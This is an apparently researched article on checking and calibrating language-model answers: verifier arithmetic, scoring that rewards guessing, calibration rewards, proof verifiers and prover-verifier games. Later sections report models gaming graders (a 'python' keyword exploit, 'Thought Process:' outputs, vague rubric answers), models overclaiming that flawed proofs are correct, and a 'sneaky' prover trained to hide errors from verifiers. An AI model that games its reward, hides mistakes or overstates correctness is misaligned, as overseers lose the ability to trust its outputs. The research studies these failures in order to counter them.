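Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers (a true positive rate of 0.9) and rejects 60% of wrong ones (a true negative rate of 0.6). If 50 of 100 answers are right, it accepts 45 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so 45 of the 65 accepted answers, or 69%, are right. If 90 of the 100 are right, it accepts 81 right answers and 4 wrong ones, so 95% of the accepted answers are right.

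The second result looks much better, but the verifier is exactly the same, and 40% of the errors pass in both cases. Most of the 95% was there before any checking. In general, if p is the share of answers that are right to begin with, TPR the true positive rate and TNR the true negative rate, the share of accepted answers that are right is

p × TPR ÷ [p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − TNR)].

Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by TPR ÷ (1 − TNR), which here is 0.9 ÷ 0.4, or 2.25. Even odds become 2.25 to 1, and odds of 9 to 1 become 20.25 to 1.

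The third row of the next table keeps the same true positive rate but uses the true negative rate of 0.17 that Zhou and colleagues measured on a strong model's errors. Counts are per 100 answers.

| Right before checking | True negative rate | Right, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, rejected | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.6 | 45 | 20 | 5 | 30 | 69% |
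| 90 | 0.6 | 81 | 4 | 9 | 6 | 95% |
| 90 | 0.17 | 81 | 8.3 | 9 | 1.7 | 91% |

In the third row, the verifier rejects nine right answers and fewer than two wrong ones, and accuracy rises by only about one point. A rejection is also weaker evidence of an error when more of the answers are right. When half the answers are right, 30 of the 35 rejected answers are wrong, but when 90 are right and the true negative rate is 0.6, most of the rejected answers are right.

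Drawing more answers doesn't solve this. If a model solves a hard problem in one attempt out of ten, the odds that an answer is correct are 1 to 9, and acceptance by the first verifier raises them to 1 to 4. A system that keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer will therefore be wrong 80% of the time, however many attempts it is allowed. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that false acceptances limit accuracy in this way for any imperfect verifier, including a set of program tests that misses some bugs. If accepted errors do harm, the best number of attempts is often below ten.

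An imperfect check can still be worthwhile when the original answers are poor and their errors are easy to spot. On fairly easy maths problems, filtering the answers with GPT-4o cut Gemma2-27B's lead over the smaller Gemma2-9B from 10.3 to 2.5 percentage points.

### Results that point the other way

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the gap as the accuracy of the answers after a verifier has filtered or reweighted them, minus the accuracy of the original answers. For the verifier in the arithmetic above, this gap is 19 points when half the original answers are right and 5 points when 90% are.

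The largest Qwen-2 model tested, with 72 billion parameters, correctly answered 41% of the questions in Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google. Filtering the model's answers by its own judgment of them changed this accuracy by less than one percentage point, and the smaller models gained no more. One would expect this if judging a fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it.

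An easy check doesn't guarantee a gap either, because the model still has to be able to carry it out. Song and colleagues also gave models 288 four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, and only the largest models gained from checking their own solutions. Qwen-2 72B's accuracy rose from 9% to 26%, while the smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing. Song and colleagues suspect that the models' training text contains plenty of maths being checked but very little Sudoku.

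In other tests, models seem to answer better than they judge. *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 answered 88% of 905 trivia questions correctly but judged other models' answers correctly only 80% of the time. It also did not mark about 8% of its own correct answers as correct. The 80% is an average across models. GPT-4's verdicts were 88% and 87% accurate on two models that wrote clear answers, but 64% accurate on Vicuna-13B, which often added invented questions to its answers.

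Google's PaLM 2 scored slightly higher at checking answers than at producing them, with 70% of its verdicts and 66% of its answers correct. This is weak evidence that checking is easier, because verdict accuracy depends on how many of the answers being checked are right. When PaLM 2 checked GPT-4's answers, 79% of its verdicts were correct, but accepting every answer would have scored about 88%.

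*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) found that on 10 of 13 language tasks, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote better responses than people did but was worse than people at picking the right response from a list. This doesn't show that the models were worse at picking than at writing, though the paper is often cited as evidence that models generate better than they understand. More relevant here, GPT-4's accuracy at picking depended on the wrong options. It picked the correct summary of an article every time when the alternatives were off-topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong.

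### What reconciles them

Davidson and colleagues use coverage to explain why they found no gap between producing and checking answers on Natural Questions. If the models had seen these facts often enough, they would have learned to do both equally well. This can't be the whole explanation, because the best model still got 59% of the answers wrong. The gap would also disappear if a model knew some facts well and had hardly seen the rest, since it could neither produce nor recognize the answers it lacked. Only facts it had seen a few times would show a gap.

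The source of the wrong answers matters at least as much. Davidson and colleagues made their wrong answers by changing a number or swapping a name. In the Natural Questions test, the wrong answers were the model's own, and Kadavath and colleagues found that models judge their own answers less well than they judge answers from smaller models. A model that is good at rejecting a random date can easily be bad at rejecting a wrong date it would have given itself.

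A verifier is most likely to help if it has something the generator lacked, such as a quick test, an answer key, a source or different training. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models gain little from checking their own solutions because they favour reasoning that resembles their own. Checking by a model from another family often helped more, but the benefit shrank as the two models' solutions became more alike. Stronger models were worse at improving their own answers and better at improving those of other families.

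Models trained differently can still tend to make the same errors. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash accepted the same false values of the share index 3.3 times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated.

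## Training models to state their confidence truthfully

A separate verifier may make the same mistakes as the model it checks. Developers can instead train the answering model to state how sure it is, so readers know which answers need checking. Models can learn to do this, but the usual way of scoring them trains them not to.

### Why tests reward guessing

Suppose a model's best answer has a 10% chance of being right. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, answering scores 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" scores zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice on a test marked this way, whatever the model believes about the answer. Of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed, only WildBench gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and its grading instructions could still give "I don't know" a lower score (3 or 4 out of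 10) than a fair answer with hallucinations (5 or 6).

A model can therefore score higher on accuracy while making far more errors. On the factual questions in SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. When both models were prompted to guess because errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the ordinary test came from abstaining.

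A penalty for errors changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs L points and an abstention scores zero, an answer with probability p of being right earns on average

p − (1 − p)L.

This is positive only if p is above L/(1 + L), the threshold for abstention given earlier. With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then earns 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2.

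The right penalty for an error depends on how the model is used, since an invented acronym does less harm than a wrong weight limit for a lift. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", in which each question includes the rules for scoring errors and abstentions. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

### Four models that knew the stakes

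Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models of the time. In the prompts, they expressed the penalty as an equivalent credit for abstaining, so a penalty of 3 became "abstaining earns 75% credit". They also tested the two-answer check described earlier, in which a model abstains if its two answers disagree. The table gives the average score per question, without and with the check.

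| Model | Rubric not stated, no penalty | With check | Stated, no penalty | With check | Stated, penalty of 1 | With check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check raised every model's score with a stated rubric but lowered every score on the ordinary test, so a developer seeking a high leaderboard rank would leave it out. The gains with no penalty come from a different procedure, in which the model never abstains and picks the better of its two answers. Just telling Claude Opus 4.5 to guess raised its accuracy by nine points.

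Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. At a penalty of 3, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 75%, but a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers it gave were right. With one exception, the models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough.

As Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, open rubrics have a practical weakness because people rarely state a threshold when they ask a question. The scoring also doesn't account for hedged answers such as "probably 1969, but I'm not sure". A stated probability handles both problems, because each reader can apply their own threshold to it.

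### A reward for honest probabilities

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to give such a probability. The model reasons, answers and then writes its confidence q, a number between 0 and 1. Its reward is

correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters have used since 1950. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 10% confidence, a right answer earns only 0.19, but a wrong one loses just 0.01.

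If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by reporting the true probability. Its expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If truthfully reported, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09.

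Without the first term, which rewards correctness, a model could get a perfect Brier score every time by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence, while an honest answer with 50% confidence would lose 0.25 on average. With that term included, the absurd answer receives a reward of 0 and the honest one receives 0.25 on average.

Some scoring rules that reward true probabilities cannot replace the Brier score here. The logarithmic rule is one, because its penalty has no upper limit. Under that rule, an answer with a truthful confidence of 50% has an expected reward of 0.5 + ln 0.5, or −0.19, which is worse than the zero earned by an absurd answer given with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues show that their result extends to other scoring rules only if the penalty is bounded.

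### What the training achieved

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two passages. They removed one or both passages from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They tested it on similar questions and on six other sets of questions on trivia, maths, science and common sense.

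| Training | HotpotQA: right | AUROC | Calibration error | Other sets: right | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

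The calibration reward reduced accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one percentage point and almost eliminated the calibration error there. The calibration gain on the other datasets matters more, because rewarding correctness alone had made calibration on them worse than before training. The separate classifier, trained to predict whether answers are right, did nearly as well on familiar questions but less well on new ones.

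The calibration reward accounts for most of the improvement. Damani and colleagues asked the model trained for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, and its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibration reward had an error of 0.03, which rose to only 0.09 when they told it to skip that analysis. Skipping it also made the responses less than half as long.

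The results on maths were less clear. After training on maths problems, the calibration reward and the separate classifier gave the same calibration error (0.10), but the classifier was better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones (AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67). Briefly training the model to imitate written examples first closed that gap, but it also cut accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%.

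### Confidence before and after reasoning

Before a model starts on a problem, it can estimate only how often it solves problems like that one. Once it has an answer, it can estimate whether that answer is right. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) argues that training should treat these as two separate estimates. Suppose a model solves a problem in six of ten attempts. The training target for its confidence before reasoning is 60% in all ten attempts, and the target afterwards is 100% in the six that succeeded and 0% in the four that failed.

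They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on maths problems. The calibration error of its final confidence was 0.028, compared with 0.092 for the reward that Damani and colleagues use and 0.059 for the best method with a single confidence. Accuracy was about one point lower than with a reward for correctness alone. They picked each method's best checkpoint using the same problems on which they report results, so all these figures are slightly too favourable.

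Swapping the two targets made almost no difference to this model's calibration on maths, but on three sets of other questions it made calibration worse for both this model and a larger one. Finlay and colleagues suggest that the first estimate teaches the model to recognize questions it can't solve, before a persuasive argument interferes. On these three sets, reasoning moved the smaller model's confidence slightly in the right direction, raising it by an average of 5 percentage points when its answer was right and lowering it by 3.6 when it was wrong.

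### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

Damani and colleagues give one reward to the whole response, so a badly judged confidence lowers the reward for a sound solution, and training reinforces that solution less. Two newer methods, DCPO and CoCA, calculate separate rewards. The reward for correctness affects only the reasoning and the answer, and the reward for calibration affects only the stated confidence.

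A model can also learn to solve problems first and to state its confidence afterward. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026) rewards confidence with the logarithmic rule, and the second stage of its two-stage version, ReDoubt, trains only the model's confidence. The flaw in the logarithmic rule then does no harm, because the model can no longer raise its reward by changing its answer to an absurd one.

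### A wider starting spread

All these methods depend on which confidences the model states during training. Reinforcement learning samples several responses to a question and makes the better-scoring ones more likely, so it can't reinforce a confidence of 30% if the model never states it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that three open models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, and kept to a few high values even when they were wrong.

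The habit persisted after training with the calibration reward. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. It had learned to switch between a few high confidence values, which improved the average match between confidence and accuracy without showing which problems were hard.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a stage of ordinary training on examples before reinforcement learning begins. The model answers each question 50 times, and each response gets a target confidence halfway between the share of right answers and its own score, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 20 of the 50 are right, the target is 70% for the right ones and 20% for the wrong ones. The training set includes equal numbers of responses for every target value, so the model practises the whole range. It learns low confidence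 from its wrong responses without learning to imitate their reasoning.

The table gives calibration error in percentage points for Qwen3-8B after training on maths, averaged over eight sets of maths problems and eight sets of general questions.

| Method | Maths | Maths, with CalibSFT | General | General, with CalibSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correctness only | 31.5 | – | 51.5 | – |
| One reward for everything (Damani) | 14.5 | 8.6 | 31.2 | 18.2 |
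| DCPO | 12.2 | 10.4 | 32.4 | 17.3 |
| CoCA | 20.0 | 18.5 | 24.1 | 18.9 |
| ReDoubt | 16.9 | 14.3 | 24.0 | 18.9 |

CalibSFT helped every method, and with it they performed almost equally well on general questions. Without it, separating the rewards had no consistent advantage. CoCA and ReDoubt did better than the single reward on general questions and worse on maths, while DCPO showed the opposite pattern. The methods also differ in other ways, such as when the model states its confidence, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the rewards. The results suggest that the range of confidences a model tries matters at least as much as the design of the reward.

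CalibSFT works less well without reinforcement learning afterwards. Alone, it improved calibration on general questions but lowered the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61. The model's average confidence was more realistic, but its confidence was less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Several answers, each with a confidence

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends the calibration reward to several answers at once, so that a doctor can see what else to consider when the model has only 40% confidence in its top answer. In one example, a model lists tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30% for a feverish, underweight patient who is coughing up blood.

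On a set of medical cases with several acceptable diagnoses, lists of three diagnoses contained an average of 0.77 correct ones. Three separate attempts by a model trained to give one answer contained an average of 0.65 and used nearly three times as many tokens. But the first diagnosis on the list was correct only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model, so the method suits someone who will consider the whole list.

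### Does training create the knowledge or only express it?

The earlier evidence on hidden states suggested that models often have a better estimate of their accuracy than the one they state. If so, calibration training may mainly improve how well models put that internal estimate into words. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, using a reward equivalent to the one Damani and colleagues use.

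On factual questions, training reduced calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of the model's errors that were strongly overconfident fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. Training therefore taught the model when to express doubt but added little to its knowledge of the answers.

Guo and colleagues also measured which confidence value the hidden state pointed to at each layer, just before the model wrote the number. Before training, right and wrong answers both ended up at high values. After training, the late layers moved many wrong answers towards low values. The structure of the hidden states otherwise changed little, and the model's word choices changed mostly at the confidence figure. One would expect this if training had improved the translation into a stated confidence and left the reasoning unchanged.

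Damani and colleagues trained a simple probe on the last layer of the model rewarded only for correctness. The probe's AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.55, far below the 0.69 that calibration training reached, so it couldn't recover the full signal. The signal may have been in other layers, or in a form that such a probe can't read, but these results don't prove that all of it was there from the start.

In a second experiment, Guo and colleagues trained a model to write a special marker in the middle of its reasoning whenever it was unsure of a fact. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it. A wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and scored zero with it. The training changed the model's later layers much more than confidence training did. A system that used the marker to decide when to look something up caught 576 of 653 wrong answers, compared with 128 of 848 before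 training.

### Current models on AA-Omniscience

Companies rarely disclose how they train their models to express confidence, but tests can show how often a model answers when it should abstain. Jackson and colleagues built the AA-Omniscience benchmark from 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the penalty for an error is 1 and an abstention scores zero.

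Leading models scored only slightly above zero when the benchmark appeared in November 2025 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The current version drops questions that had become too easy, and Artificial Analysis gives Claude Fable 5.2 the top score on it, 67. The model's accuracy is 79%, so it must answer about 12% of the questions wrongly and leave about 9% unanswered or partly answered.

The hallucination rate, by contrast, is the share of wrong answers among only the questions that the model didn't get right. For Claude Fable 5.2, it is 12 out of 21, or about 57%. A model with 40% right and 30% wrong would have a lower rate, 50%, although it makes more than twice as many errors. The rate measures how a model behaves when it lacks the answer, not how often users will get a false one.

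More guessing can cancel out the benefit of more knowledge, as it did in an earlier pair of models. On the previous version of the benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1 was right 67.2% of the time and Claude Fable 5 65.4%, with hallucination rates of 72.6% and 63.6% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Those figures imply wrong answers to 23.8% and 22.0% of all questions, so the newer model's 1.8-point gain in right answers came with an equal rise in wrong ones.

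Gemini 4 Carbon, which has a hallucination rate of 4%, scores no higher than 64, so it answered at most about two-thirds of the questions correctly. Which model is better depends on how much an error matters. Suppose a model with a 4% hallucination rate gets 60% of the questions right and 1.6% wrong (4% of the remaining 40%). At a penalty of 1, it scores 58 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67. At a penalty of 3, with the same answers, it would score 55 and Claude Fable 5.2 would score 43. An open rubric would test whether models abstain more when told about the higher penalty.

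### New kinds of question

The calibration reward guarantees honesty only on questions like those in training. A model trained on maths could learn that it is right about 80% of the time, then report the same confidence on subjects it knows nothing about. Good calibration on a benchmark may therefore not extend to the questions people actually ask.

The evidence supports part of this objection. Calibration training lowered calibration error on unfamiliar questions too, compared with rewarding correctness alone, and sometimes by more than on familiar ones. But the remaining error was usually larger on unfamiliar questions. The model that Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA had seven times as much calibration error on other datasets as on HotpotQA. It also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers when only one could be right.

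How well the training carries over depends on the new questions. After training on maths, Finlay and colleagues' larger model, with 30 billion parameters, had a calibration error of 0.022 on maths and 0.025 on graduate-level science questions. The error rose to 0.111 on trivia and 0.399 on SimpleQA, where only about 5% of the model's answers were right. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence on SimpleQA was about 45%. Training with a reward for correctness alone gave a far larger error there, 0.942, which means the model was almost certain of nearly all its wrong answers.

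So the training was least reliable where the model knew least, which is where a reader most needs a warning. AA-Omniscience doesn't settle whether commercial models have the same problem, because its published and unpublished questions are of the same kinds. Scores on the two sets were almost identical across 86 commercial models, so the models haven't simply memorized the published questions.

As with other uncertainty scores, a user can recalibrate the stated confidence on marked answers from the new subject, but this doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence. On SimpleQA, that ranking was only moderately informative (AUROC 0.67), so many wrong answers would still rank above right ones after recalibration.

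## Training models to check claims

A model's stated confidence covers only its own answer. Developers can also train a model to verify claims and solutions from any source. Such a model learns from examples, and it may be unable to learn at all unless they include falsehoods.

### What true statements can't teach

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, describe detection as a game. The detector is given a collection of possible "worlds", each a set of true statements, but is not told which one is real. It receives the real world's true statements one at a time and can check whether the language model would produce any given statement. After each step, it guesses whether the model ever produces a falsehood. It succeeds if all its guesses are right from some point on.

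In their example, the statements are numbers. World 1 contains all whole numbers from 1 upwards, world 2 the multiples of 2, world 3 the multiples of 3, and so on. Suppose world 2 is real, so the detector receives 2, 4, 6 and the other even numbers in some order. A model that produces only multiples of 4 never hallucinates, but one that produces multiples of 3 does, because 3 and 9 are false in world 2. A successful detector has to flag the second model as hallucinating but not the first.

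The theorem says that a detector can succeed only if a learner could work out which world is real from the same true statements. Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that this is possible for very few collections of worlds. It is difficult because true statements can rule out a world that is too small but never one that is too large. World 1 contains every even number, so no even number can rule it out.

A detector can succeed in the example with multiples, contrary to what Karbasi and colleagues say. In world 2, for instance, the smallest number is 2, and it must appear eventually. A detector that always takes the smallest number seen so far as the number of the world will therefore end up with the right one. The theorem still holds, and a different set of worlds illustrates it. Suppose the true statements are either all the even numbers or only those up to some limit, and the model produces every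 even number. An adversary shows the detector the number 2 over and over. Since 2 might be the only true statement, the detector must eventually flag the model as hallucinating. The adversary then repeats 4 until the detector flags the model again, then 6, and so on. The full sequence contains every even number, so the model never hallucinates, yet the detector flags it infinitely often.

The problem disappears if the detector eventually sees every possible statement labelled as true or false. The detector can then report that the model hallucinates as soon as it sees a statement labelled false that the model would produce. In world 2, the number 3 is labelled false, so the detector catches the model that produces multiples of 3. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this works for any countable collection of worlds.

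The rule also shows how weak a guarantee "in the limit" is in practice. The detector will eventually be right, but nobody can predict when or tell that it has happened. It learns no general difference between truth and falsehood, because it catches a model only when the list reaches a falsehood that the model produces. It also needs every label to be correct, and its verdict covers the whole model, whereas a user wants to know about one claim. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled falsehoods a detector needs, how much computation it takes and what happens if some labels are wrong. The result supports training verifiers on wrong answers as well as right ones, but it doesn't show how good those verifiers will be.

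### Rewarding correct verdicts

Maths problems with known answers are an easy source of both kinds of label. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, had models write several solutions to each problem and used a program to compare the final answers with the answer key. They discarded problems that a model never solved and kept equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a model couldn't do well by always giving the same verdict. Each model then judged its own solutions and received a reward when its verdict matched the label, but none for solving problems.

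The table compares this with ordinary training, which rewards right answers. The verdicts are on another model's solutions, and the last two columns show averages over six sets of maths problems.

| Model | Verdicts right: before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge | Problems solved: trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
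| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

Training to judge helped the smallest model most. The largest model's verdicts improved almost as much from training to solve problems, so training to judge may matter less as models grow. More surprisingly, models that had only practised judging solved about as many problems as those that had practised solving, and the 7-billion-parameter model used about a quarter of the tokens. Chen and colleagues think it became better at recognizing when its reasoning had gone wrong. They tested only maths and leave open whether the benefit extends to other subjects.

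### Grading the critique

A verifier can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2* when they trained a model to check mathematical proofs written in ordinary language, without a proof assistant. Experts gave each proof a score of 1 if it was complete, 0.5 if it had minor errors and 0 if it was fundamentally flawed. The verifier wrote a critique and predicted the score, and its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the experts'. A verifier that correctly gave a flawed proof 0 therefore earned the full reward even if its critique described flaws that did not exist.

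The team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the errors a critique reports exist and justify its score. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating raised the average quality of the verifier's critiques from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier also measured that quality, so some of the gain may come from critiques that exploit its mistakes.

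The team then trained a model to write proofs and assess them honestly. Its reward was

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of its own score × quality of its critique.

The model scores 1 for a perfect proof with an accurate assessment. For a fatally flawed proof, it scores 0.24 if it correctly explains why the proof fails and 0 if it calls the proof perfect. Without such training, the model tended to claim that its proofs were correct even when a separate verifier easily found errors.

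Better proofs contain subtler errors, which take experts longer to find. In the last two rounds of training, the team replaced the experts' labels with automatic ones. The verifier wrote many critiques of each proof, and the meta-verifier checked the errors they reported, which is easier than finding them. A proof received a low score if enough of the critiques that gave it that score held up, and a score of 1 if none of the reported errors held up. In spot checks, the automatic labels agreed well with the experts' judgments. But a proof also receives a score of 1 if every critique misses its errors, which trains the next verifier to miss them too.

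The final model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics competition in which the best human score was 90. It also solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts marked its proofs, so the results don't depend on the model's own verifier.

### Solvers that learn to be checkable

Another approach is to train the solver to write solutions that a weaker verifier can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI describe the problem this addresses in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. When they rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for correct answers to school arithmetic, its solutions became longer and eventually almost unreadable. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution made more mistakes than they had on solutions from before the training.

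Their remedy was a game in which one model, the prover, plays two roles. The "helpful" role is rewarded for correct solutions that convince a much smaller verifier, and the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that do. The verifier then trains on solutions from both roles before the next round. Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. The helpful prover solved more problems, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately, so making solutions easier for a small model to check also made them easier for people to check. The sneaky solutions became harder for people to reject, so the game may also produce a model that is good at hiding mistakes, although that test had design flaws.

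The method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's power. When the two had equal power, the verifier didn't become harder to fool, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes.

Training a model to write readable solutions also made it less accurate, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) report that the helpful prover got about 60% of the problems right, compared with about 80% for a model trained only for correctness. They split the work between a solver, trained only to be correct, and a translator, trained to rewrite the solver's solutions in a form that a verifier can check. With small models, the solver got 57.0% of problems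 right and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a single model trained in the older way. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people find the translations easier to check. The translator also has to argue for the 43% of answers that are wrong, so the method is only safe if the verifier rejects those arguments.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that developers have used these games mainly in training. Self-proving models are closer to a safeguard for users, because they must convince a fixed, hand-written verifier every time they answer. That verifier must reject wrong answers from any prover, including provers that haven't been trained yet.

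### When the grader makes mistakes

Most of this training relies on a grader that is sometimes wrong. The harm from its mistakes depends mainly on whether the model can learn to cause them.

A grader that accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, like the verifier in the earlier arithmetic, gives right answers an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.4. The gap is 0.5, half that of a perfect grader, so if the mistakes are random, the model still learns in the right direction but about half as fast. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of such errors. In one, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a 7-billion-parameter model still reached 72.0% on a maths test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But a Llama model in the same study collapsed when they reversed 30%.

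Grader errors that the model can trigger are far more dangerous, because training reinforces any output that earns above-average reward. In one experiment, the grader accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python", and the model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. In another, the grader was a language model that tended to accept stock opening phrases in place of a solution. By the end of training, 94% of the outputs were just "Thought Process:". A grader's error rate before training is therefore a poor guide to its reliability during training, since outputs that exploit a rare error can become the most common ones.

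Programs that compare final answers with a key usually err by rejecting right answers written in an unexpected format. On one maths test, such a program rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model grading the same test accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers. In subjects without an answer key, a language model usually has to do the grading.

A developer who watches only the reward may not notice the problem. Suppose a grader accepts 60% of a model's answers, and 10% of those are wrong. Later it accepts 80%, and 40% of those are wrong. The reward has risen from 60% to 80%, but the share of all answers that are both accepted and right has fallen from 54% to 48%. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that, in general, even the complete training record can't reveal such a fall. The grader gives the same rewards whether the answers it accepts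 are right or wrong, so both cases produce the same record, and a monitor that reads it will raise an alarm equally often in both.

The proof applies to monitors whose only information about correctness comes from the grader's verdicts. A person reading the outputs could see that "Thought Process:" isn't a solution. Moya and colleagues propose using such outside information systematically, by having an auditor check whether some accepted answers are actually correct and using the results to correct the training. In their experiment with a language model, correctness had been falling while reward rose, and the audits reversed the decline.

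### Weak and strong graders

For open questions in medicine and science, developers often replace the answer key with a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain. A language model grades each point as met or not met. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the grader's quality matters by training the same 7-billion-parameter model with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also graded the answers, but its grades were not used in training.

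At regular intervals, the researchers examined the rubric points for which the model had just begun to receive credit. The last column shows how much of this new credit all three panel members rejected.

| Grader | Subject | Agreement with panel before training | New credit that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
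| Strong | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training, most of the progress the weak grader measured was reward hacking. The strong grader reduced this sharply, but the panel still judged about a fifth of the new credit it gave to be undeserved. The true share may be higher, because the measure counts only points that all three panel members rejected.

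The two graders made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, although the weak one made about seven times as many. In about 36% of the mistakes, a point had several parts and the grader gave credit for an answer that covered only some of them. In another 35%, it gave credit for something that the answer only implied or left out. In the rest, it accepted a related idea, or just the right topic, in place of the specific claim. All of these mistakes can reward a model for writing vaguely about the right subjects, which makes its claims harder to check.

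The researchers also found a warning sign that doesn't need the panel. They measured how much more probability the model assigned to answers written with the rubric in view when it could see the rubric than when it couldn't. In all four runs, this difference closely tracked the panel's grades and stopped shrinking around the time real improvement stopped. Moya and colleagues' proof allows for such signs, but it means that nobody can rely on them in every case.

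### Paying for a verdict that nobody checks

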